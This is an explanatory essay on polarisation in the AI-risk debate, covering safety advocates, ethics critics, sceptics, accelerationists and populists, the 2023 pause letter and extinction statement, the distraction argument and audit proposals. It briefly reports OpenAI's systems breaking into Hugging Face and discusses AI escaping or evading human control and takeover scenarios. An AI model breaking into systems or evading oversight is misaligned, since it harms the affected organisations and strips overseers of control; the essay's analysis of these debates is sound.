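# AI-safety advocates and the critics who reject their framing: cooperation, hostility and whether communication strategy can reduce polarisation

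## The camps in the AI risk debate and what polarisation means

Researchers, company executives, campaigners and politicians disagree about which harms from AI matter most, how likely the worst of them are, and what governments should do. Some warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Their critics fall into several camps. Some say the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, some expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and some want it developed faster. In September 2026, during a wave of public warnings, The New York Times wrote of "increasingly entrenched rival factions" in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

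Much of the dispute is about framing, which means choosing which harm, cause and remedy to put first when describing a problem. Two people can agree that an AI system might one day escape human control and that a hiring algorithm is rejecting qualified applicants now, but still quarrel over which an open letter should mention first.

### Safety advocates and their critics

Safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Much of their writing is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reduces their case to two premises. The first is that it is possible to build machines far better than humans at the skills a takeover would require, and that these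 may arrive fairly soon. The second is that such machines may develop goals of their own and rank them above human welfare, unless their makers "align" them, that is, give them goals compatible with human values. If both are true, building ever more capable systems without solving alignment risks disaster. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, says his sympathies are with this side.

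Well-known safety advocates include Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who used to work at Google, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity by the mid-2030s. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, lists effective altruists separately. Their movement began with reducing global poverty and now puts much of its effort into existential risk. According to the guide, effective altruists fund safety work while others do the research and campaigning, but the two groups overlap heavily. Holden Karnofsky, for example, founded Coefficient Giving, a major funder of safety work, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) reports that safety advocates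 tend to want licences for the most capable models, compulsory audits before release and an international regime to coordinate standards.

According to Häggström, AI-safety advocates seldom object to the work of ethics researchers, but they resent being told to stop talking about extinction, especially by people who do not explain where the argument fails. Their disagreement with those who expect gradual change is more technical. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling systems whose goals they have not aligned.

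Ethics critics are researchers and campaigners who focus on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and who object to prioritising catastrophic risks. The most prominent is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the failings of large language models. Meredith Whittaker, another ethics critic, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". Their institutions include the AI Now Institute, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and the academic conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the difference between the fields to how each diagnoses a failure. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers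 look at the institutions around the system and the old inequalities it reproduces, and ask whose interests the objective served. Engineers complain that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

The best-known objection from this camp is the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru also says company heads market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, in order to escape liability under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Émile Torres, a critic who has written with her, argues that safety advocates and those who want faster AI grew out of the same futurist movements, and that the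 advocates will rejoin the race as soon as they think they have solved alignment.

Normal-technology sceptics expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity or the internet did, and doubt forecasts of sudden superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of adoption by people and organisations. Hospitals, firms and laws take years to adapt, even when a new model appears suddenly. Their main precedent is electric power, whose productivity gains took nearly forty years to show after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor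 say their argument about economic impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. AI's run of mathematical proofs in 2026 therefore does not refute the argument, though it does make it depend more on the claim that organisations will remain the bottleneck.

Risk is different because an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) and base their case on resilience instead, through better software patching, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and help for hospitals and power grids. They think safety advocates favour restrictions that would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They fault both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as something like a separate species.

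Accelerationists want AI developed faster and see most safety regulation as harmful. They expect AI to bring medical advances and higher living standards, and the more nationalist among them argue that any slowdown would give China the lead. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto lists existential risk among the enemies of progress; David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser; and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against advocates of regulation. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to an Agence France-Presse guide in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, accelerationists describe their opponents as a well-financed doomsday cult and a front for companies that want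 regulation to crush their rivals.

Gebru and the accelerationists both accuse the AI companies of shaping regulation to their own advantage. Gebru thinks the companies want weak rules, while the accelerationists think they want rules so burdensome that only the largest companies can afford to comply. A safety advocate who answers Gebru by backing strict licensing gives the accelerationists more evidence for their accusation.

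Populists on the left and right share much of the alarm about AI but distrust the companies that voice it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as a tool of "oligarchs", wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator exists, and a one-time 50 per cent tax on the leading AI firms to fill a public wealth fund. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) expressed a similar mood in the left-wing press. On the right, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon talks about lost jobs, child safety and the power of the technology industry, and Senator Josh Hawley has co-sponsored a bill that would let people sue over harm from AI systems as they would over any defective product. These populists treat a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as partly a confession, because he is building the technology he warns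 about.

### Where the split came from

The safety community began with philosophical writing about machines more intelligent than people, above all by Yudkowsky and by Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2016 Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about such machines into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its reward and how people can supervise work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism supplied a moral reason to work on these questions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community then grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this happened outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the researchers involved escaped academia's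 problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

AI ethics has different origins from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller trace it to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Two conferences founded in 2018, FAccT and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, became its main venues. Graduate students entering either field had little reason to read the other's founding texts.

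The split was visible well before ChatGPT. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had already called talk of superintelligence a distraction from real problems by the time Baum (2016) wrote about the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two years later, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*.

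*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) made the standard early case against dividing near-term from long-term concerns. It described two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities, and called it a mistake to treat them as disconnected. It argued that people worried about the distant future should care about the present because today's policies and collaborations may determine what is possible later, and that people worried about the present could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning.

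In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that time was the real issue in the near-term/long-term distinction. They found that it combined four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. The answers can vary independently. A present-day algorithm, for example, might entrench an inequality for generations, and researchers divided into near-term and long-term camps can miss this long-term effect of a near-term technology. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), called the split "fuzzy" and added that it was only one way to divide the field. The terms have since become less accurate. By 2024 many researchers expected the decisive advances within ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" altogether. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development brought the specialists'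 quarrel into the newspapers.

### How well the labels fit

The camps fit people only roughly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and told the US Senate that he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was saying that progress would be gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's own systems had broken into the AI start-up Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down. The New York Times classed him as "shifted". His public statements alone don't show whether he was following the evidence or his company's interests.

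The philosopher Dan Williams doesn't fit neatly into any one camp. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he calls himself a responsible sceptic and doubts that AI will soon automate its own improvement, quickly surpass human ability and remake the world within a few years. But he grants that the believers are right about the direction of change, that the best sceptical arguments dispute only its speed and scale, and that the chance the believers are right about those too should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Narayanan has also moved some way towards the safety advocates. He told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that "we're not AI skeptics", and in a 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build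 better AI systems. In September 2026 he still doubted that an intelligence explosion was near, but he named a fully closed loop of self-improvement as an important target for regulation, as many safety advocates would.

Sources disagree even on the number of camps. Tran borrows a scheme of three from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, which groups Narayanan and Kapoor with people who worry mainly about bias and corporate concentration. Texas Public Radio keeps those two groups apart. Researchers are also hard to sort by their publications. Roytburg and Miller classified authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics, using the keywords in their work, and 51 per cent came out as mixed.

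Who counts as an ally also changes with the question. Häggström points out that three camps can be split two against one in three ways, and that somebody has proposed each split. At a public debate in 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, Yann LeCun, whom he classes as an accelerationist, joined Melanie Mitchell, whom he classes as an ethicist, against two safety advocates. The ethicists and safety advocates are on the same side when the question is whether governments should restrain AI companies. Torres groups the safety advocates with the accelerationists, arguing that the two camps have shared origins. A safety advocate who wants better relations with "the critics" therefore has to decide which critics, and on what question.

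### Kinds of polarisation

People use the word "polarisation" for at least four things. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions on a question. For example, some safety advocates want governments to license frontier models, while Kapoor and Narayanan warn that licensing would permanently expand state power over research. This disagreement involves no ill will, and courteous discussion might not narrow it.

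Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people because they belong to the other camp. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to the field, reported that the ethics and safety communities "despise each other", and compared them to the feuding Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström thinks this is overstated and that the hostility is lopsided, because he found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists. Häggström is a party to the dispute and was counting published complaints, and neither he nor Aaronson measured how ordinary members of either community feel.

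In a third kind, people think their opponents' views are more extreme or more foolish than they are. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument does not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about whether work on the risk today is important and tractable, and that the idea of two opposed camps may have kept them from noticing. Safety advocates can make the same error by treating the normal-technology thesis as a claim that AI is trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote much of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to such misreadings, and remark that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

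Finally, social separation concerns who works with whom. Researchers can measure it by homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1 per cent among researchers who published safety or ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. This single figure for the whole period does not show whether the communities are becoming more separate.

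These quantities need not move together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics papers grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Yet complaints that safety was diverting attention surged in 2023, during the same period. The evidence of convergence is weak, because papers can use similar wording and still disagree, and AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

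Two sides can move closer on policy without thinking better of each other. When Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, he moved closer to what Sanders wants, but there is no sign that Sanders thinks better of AI executives for it. People can also become friendlier while discovering that they disagree about more than they thought, as two researchers might after spending a day working through their differences.

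### What a communication strategy can change

A safety advocate who wants to improve matters can change four things, one of which is the message. Häggström, for example, now advises against arguing from the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now, an argument common among effective altruists. He prefers to say that AI may kill people alive today, and their families, within years, and he thinks ethics critics would find this easier to take seriously.

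The messenger also matters. Followers often take their position from an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader about which view their group holds. A conservative audience is likely to hear the same warning about superintelligence differently when it comes from Bannon than when it comes from Amodei, whose company sells AI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways for AI safety and AI ethics to deal with their tensions: open attempts to discredit the other side, refusal to engage, polite coexistence, and what they call critical bridging. Coexistence can look like engagement, because people at a conference with a safety track and an ethics track can socialise without having to answer hard questions from the other side. Critical bridging requires more, such as a workshop where the two sides argue under agreed rules, or an evaluation method they design together.

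Alliance means acting jointly on a bill, a letter or a campaign, which people can do without coming to agree with each other. Sanders and Bannon shared a platform at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, although Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI technology.

Whether a communication strategy works depends on which of four outcomes it is meant to change. The first is belief, meaning how dangerous people think AI is and what they think the danger consists of. The second is feeling, meaning how much people dislike or distrust the other camp. The third is cooperation, such as writing papers together or lobbying for the same clause, which can happen between people who neither agree nor like each other. The fourth is policy, meaning the laws and rules that result. A message might succeed on belief but fail on feeling, for example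 by making readers more worried about AI while confirming their view that safety advocates are cranks.

Policy is the hardest of the four to change through communication, because the camps can agree on a measure without it becoming policy. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they and people who see AI as an abnormal technology already support transparency requirements, audits, and legal protection for researchers who test models for safety. When they wrote in 2026, they had seen no concrete US federal action on any of these measures.

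## The arguments for and against making common cause

Safety advocates and ethics critics were asking for some of the same rules as early as March 2023, but this did not bring them together. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. The first work in its reference list was a paper by ethics critics, who rejected the letter within days. That exchange already included much of what the two camps still argue about.

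### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the labs against them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm from AI, public funding for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the proposal would not ban all AI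 research or systems already on the market.

The Future of Life Institute counts more than 31,000 signatories. They include Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Häggström signed, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2019 case against separating near-term from long-term concerns.

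*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, was first in the letter's reference list. The paper led to Gebru's departure from Google. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. The four replied to the letter through Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023).

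They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not be making these decisions. But they objected to how the letter described the problem, arguing that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and shift responsibility from the companies to the machines. The letter also ignored, they thought, the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to document their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce, and they wanted a say for the people affected, such as gig workers, artists, and the moderators who are traumatised by filtering AI output.

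The critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far. The signatories had asked about propaganda and automated jobs, and had proposed liability for harm. But they did not mention data workers or the artists whose work had gone into training sets, and they wanted the labs and outside experts to write the safety protocols. So although the two sides shared several demands, they disagreed about who was causing the danger and who should help write the rules.

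The institute's funding was an issue from the start. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and quoted Mitchell's complaint that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor.

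### The extinction statement

Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter text. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The centre wanted to help experts voice their most severe concerns and see how many of their colleagues shared them. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposes no remedy, people who would have disagreed about remedies could all sign it. The signatories also included Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the comparison of safety and ethics papers.

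In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms that people were already suffering. But the statement itself does not mention those harms, and critics responded to the statement, not the press release.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Lazar, the machine-learning educator Howard, and Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If signatories of the statement on extinction risk believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was distant and depended on an unforeseen scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first. The three added that people misusing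 AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They distrusted industry leaders who wanted both to sell a dangerous technology and to be in charge of protecting people from it. They wanted institutions that would deal with existing harms and be ready for new ones, and they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted superhuman systems built at all.

The dilemma leaves out people who think the danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will take ten years. They can call it a priority today without wanting to switch off today's chatbots. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave roughly this answer when he pointed out that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The dilemma applies more strongly to company heads, who were building the systems they warned about.

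Some companies have since moved towards the dilemma's other option. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quoted that sentence and called such announcements a way to manufacture public trust. If critics treat carrying on as proof of insincerity and an offer to stop as manipulation, nothing a company writes can count in its favour, though some actions still would, such as backing a binding law that costs it money.

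Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, disagreed with the statement more fundamentally. Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and housing discrimination as the real dangers, and accuses corporate labs of using poor science to direct regulators' attention to imaginary ones. Part of their case was that language models cannot reason, which is no longer tenable after the mathematical proofs of 2026. Their complaint about regulators does not depend on that claim, because a capable model can still be used to cheat workers.

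### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, sets out in full the distraction argument that many critics have made in a sentence or two. Richards and colleagues object to the phrase "global priority", but they accept that extinction by a rogue AI is possible and do not want research on existential risk to stop.

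Some arguments start from the premise that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can think about only so many problems, and funders can support only so many projects. People also copy one another's choice of what to worry about, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Few people dispute this in general, but the amount of attention that goes to AI is not fixed, and it grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A senator who starts to worry about superintelligence may neglect farm policy as a result, rather than facial recognition.

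The next premise is that the attention given to existential risk comes from present harms in particular. Critics have asserted this causal claim more often than they have tested it. Alarm about one danger could just as easily make people curious about the others. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation made new grants of $1.1 million to DAIR and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, although foundations can take many months to decide on a grant and these may have been settled before the statement came out. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the organisers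 said other forums were already handling bias and misinformation. Researchers have since tested the premise in experiments with readers.

The remaining premise is that policy follows attention, so lawmakers focused on superintelligence will write rules that do little about other harms. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the open release of models and training data. This makes sense as a way to keep a dangerous system from spreading, but open release also lets outsiders inspect models and helps small firms compete with large ones, so restricting it can weaken transparency and strengthen monopolies. Safety advocates can answer that many rules serve both purposes, and Richards and colleagues agree about one of them, keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published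 a joint letter asking for three American policies meant to address both current and future harms.

The premise about policy is the most convincing of the three, because people can check it rule by rule, and the premise about crowding out is the weakest. Even if all three were true, they would not show that the distraction is bad. That depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the two sides disagree about. If advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, it ought to take attention from other problems. Richards and colleagues see this, so they also argue that the chance is very small. They reason that AI will depend on people for its power, chips and raw materials until mining, shipping and manufacturing are fully automated, which would give people many opportunities to intervene. They compare the safety advocates' reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss is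 decisive however small its probability. The comparison does not fit the many advocates who put the probability at several per cent or more.

### Whether cooperation lends legitimacy

Some ethics critics would refuse to cooperate even if attention to existential risk took nothing away from their own work. They think joint action would lend respectability to a movement whose ideas and funders they reject.

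The central text on the ideas is by Gebru and Torres. In 2024, according to Globaia's guide to the subject, they traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, to seven interlocking ideologies. They call the bundle TESCREAL, for Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Rationalism, Cosmism, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. Adherents of most of these hope technology will remake the human species or spread it through space. Rationalism is the online community around Yudkowsky, and longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics and retains its attitudes about whose lives are valuable. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly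 test a system for safety if it has no defined task.

Defenders of the safety movement reply that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together different ideas, and that a warning can be correct whatever else the person giving it believes. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, set out both sides and note that the critics admit they are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and competing conceptions of it. On this view, someone can reject the TESCREAL conception of AI safety, with its hopes for AGI, and still want AI to be safe. The reply works against the claim that the ideology discredits the risk, but less well against the worry that people with such an ideology will make bad decisions once they have influence, because their beliefs could shape those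 decisions. Many safety advocates would accept the engineering point.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their grants helped train people who went on to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Ethics critics see a small, unrepresentative group buying influence over policy. The money does not show that the group is wrong, but it means that an ethics organisation joining a coalition with safety groups may be the poorest member, with the least control over what the coalition asks for.

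Some people who play down existential risk also have conflicts of interest. Agüera y Arcas, for example, is a vice president at Google. Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of extinction helps AI companies, such as by making their products sound powerful, even if the speaker doesn't intend it. Some ethics critics told Bristow and colleagues that they would work with safety advocates who acknowledged this. Safety advocates would give up little by doing so, since the risk can be real even if talking about it helps AI companies.

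Bender has questioned whether there is a rift to mend. In a 2023 post cited by Bristow and colleagues, she called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. She is right about the word, because a schism happens within a single community, and AI ethics and AI safety grew up separately. Separate communities can still cooperate, but her later position is a bigger obstacle. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. Someone who accepts this will see a hiring program, a chatbot and a weapon as separate systems with separate owners, rather than as parts of a common problem of "AI risk" that runs from the near term to the long term.

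Some kinds of cooperation must lend more legitimacy than others. Appearing on a stage with someone vouches for them in a way that separately supporting the same clause of a bill does not. In a legislature, though, refusing to cooperate is likely to benefit those who want no rules at all.

### Proposals for working together

In a 2021 article, Stix and Maas proposed that the camps aim for an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different and perhaps incompatible reasons. The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the decision. An ethics critic and a safety advocate could both back audits of algorithms, or limits on military AI, without first settling whether superintelligence is coming. But they would have no shared reason for the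 policy to guide them if circumstances changed and they had to amend it.

Another approach, taken from ordinary risk management, is to separate the risk itself from its politics, which AI researchers tend to discuss together. Questions about the risk include how likely it is, how bad it would be and whether anyone can reduce it. Questions about the politics include who gains when people talk about it. Companies assess unlikely disasters alongside everyday accidents, and they choose whether to tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or terminate the activity that causes it. An ethics critic could then acknowledge the extinction risk and argue for tolerating it for now, while the signatories of the pause letter were asking for temporary termination. This would give the two sides a definite disagreement to argue about. It will not satisfy critics who think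 that ranking risks on a common scale is itself political because it favours whoever chooses the scale. Those who believe that talk of extinction serves eugenic ends would object even to including it in the assessment.

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a false binary. They argue that few people fit the stereotypes of the ethicist who cares only about social harm and the safety researcher who cares only about extinction, and that the names are misleading too. "Near-term" makes bias sound temporary, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a safety problem. They also warn against sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions line up with one group identity. Sorting makes stereotypes easier to believe and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own. A safety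 researcher who tells colleagues to stop quoting "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, is one example. They think the same remedies apply to the dispute between accelerationists and people who want more caution.

They also suggest that governments assign responsibility for different risks to different departments, so that the argument about priorities doesn't have to be settled. Researchers could test disputed claims, including the claim that the two fields compete for money. Public assemblies could make some decisions instead of either group of experts.

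The article is more persuasive about the stereotypes than about the conflict. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that one root of the dispute is how likely people think it is that AI will escape control, and that this contributes to disagreements about money, regulation and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Correcting a stereotype will not change anyone's estimate of that probability. They also believe people who reject bridge-building are a minority, but they give no count. Bender, whose objections they cite, is among the best-known ethics critics.

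### A worked example: mandatory audits

The camps might reach an incompletely theorised agreement on compulsory independent audits. The signatories of the pause letter asked for them, safety advocates still do, and Kapoor and Narayanan include audits among the measures they and their opponents already support. Ethics critics have long wanted outsiders to examine the systems that companies sell. The camps' wider positions suggest what each would want from an audit law and what would lead it to withdraw support.

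| Camp | Reason to support audits | What would end the support |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Auditors might catch dangerous abilities, or signs that a system evades control, before release | A model that fails can go on sale anyway |
| Ethics critics | Auditors might document bias, data sources and working conditions, and make the company answerable | The law covers only hypothetical dangers, or the industry picks the auditors |
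| Normal-technology sceptics | Audits produce evidence about real risks without stopping anyone from building | Passing the audit becomes a licence to develop AI |
| Accelerationists | Few reasons, apart from reassuring customers | Costs that only the largest companies can afford |

Suppose a legislature drafts a law requiring an audit before release for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Safety advocates are content because the threshold covers the systems that worry them. But a program that screens job applicants may run on a model well below the threshold, so ethics critics get little from the law and ask the legislature to cover any system used in hiring, lending or policing. That change would affect thousands of employers, banks and police forces and draw in their lobbyists, and safety advocates may start to fear that the whole bill will fail, including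 the audit requirement they wanted.

The two groups also disagree about what should be published. Ethics critics want companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Safety advocates favour disclosure too, but they will not want a public report to include the details if an auditor finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The drafters could probably solve this by publishing a summary and putting the details in a confidential annex.

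Safety advocates and their critics would struggle to agree on what should happen when a model fails an audit. Banning its release would make the audit a form of licensing, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, but safety advocates would question the purpose of a law that allowed the release.

The camps agree on the word "audit" but disagree about much of what the statute would contain. Sunstein's judges, by contrast, agreed on the decision in a case but differed over the theory behind it. A joint call for audits becomes an incompletely theorised agreement in his sense only once the camps have accepted the same draft, including the threshold and the penalty.

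### The case for open conflict

One argument for continuing the quarrel is that public conflict forces people to state assumptions they could leave out of a polite exchange. The reply to the pause letter introduced longtermism and the institute's view of the future to readers who had seen only a request for a pause. The same day, the institute published answers to questions about what the pause would cover. Lazar and colleagues pressed the signatories to say how soon they expected the danger, which the statement had not specified.

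Conflict can also expose who holds power. A weaker group that agrees to be constructive often ends up discussing the stronger group's agenda, and by refusing it can at least show that somebody chose that agenda. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, makes a version of this argument about American politics in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026). She criticises colleagues who still judge proposals separately from the political context. Hendrix (2026), in *Countering Authoritarianism and the Rise of AI Dictatorships*, summarises her view as the claim that some positions that would be defensible at another time are not defensible now. For example, a rule that gives the federal government more control over AI models looks riskier to someone who thinks that government is becoming authoritarian. Safety advocates who treat licensing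 as a technical matter need an answer to that concern.

The benefits of open disagreement depend on how people argue. The reply to the pause letter named particular sentences and harms, so a signatory could have conceded some points and contested others, whereas someone who is ridiculed has no argument to answer. Bristow and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreement from what they call high conflict, in which people focus on the contest between "us" and "them" instead of the subject. They fear that the AI debate could then become partisan, as the debates over climate change and COVID-19 did.

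### What the camps said in 2025 and 2026

The leading ethics critics have not softened. In late April 2026 Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) went through the recording, with a good deal of mockery, in a podcast episode titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Hanna mainly regretted that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing before returning to superintelligence. Maréchal said that too many people in Washington were falling for the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In her account, progressives assumed that effective altruists must be allies because they were feuding with the technology right. She thought effective altruists made the mistake more tempting by funding congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks.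 Bender added that neither side of that feud represented most people on the planet.

Bender and Hanna argued that lawmakers already indulge fears of existential risk, noting that one of the nine AI forums Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 was entirely about the subject. One forum in nine is a modest share for a subject that is said to have taken over the debate.

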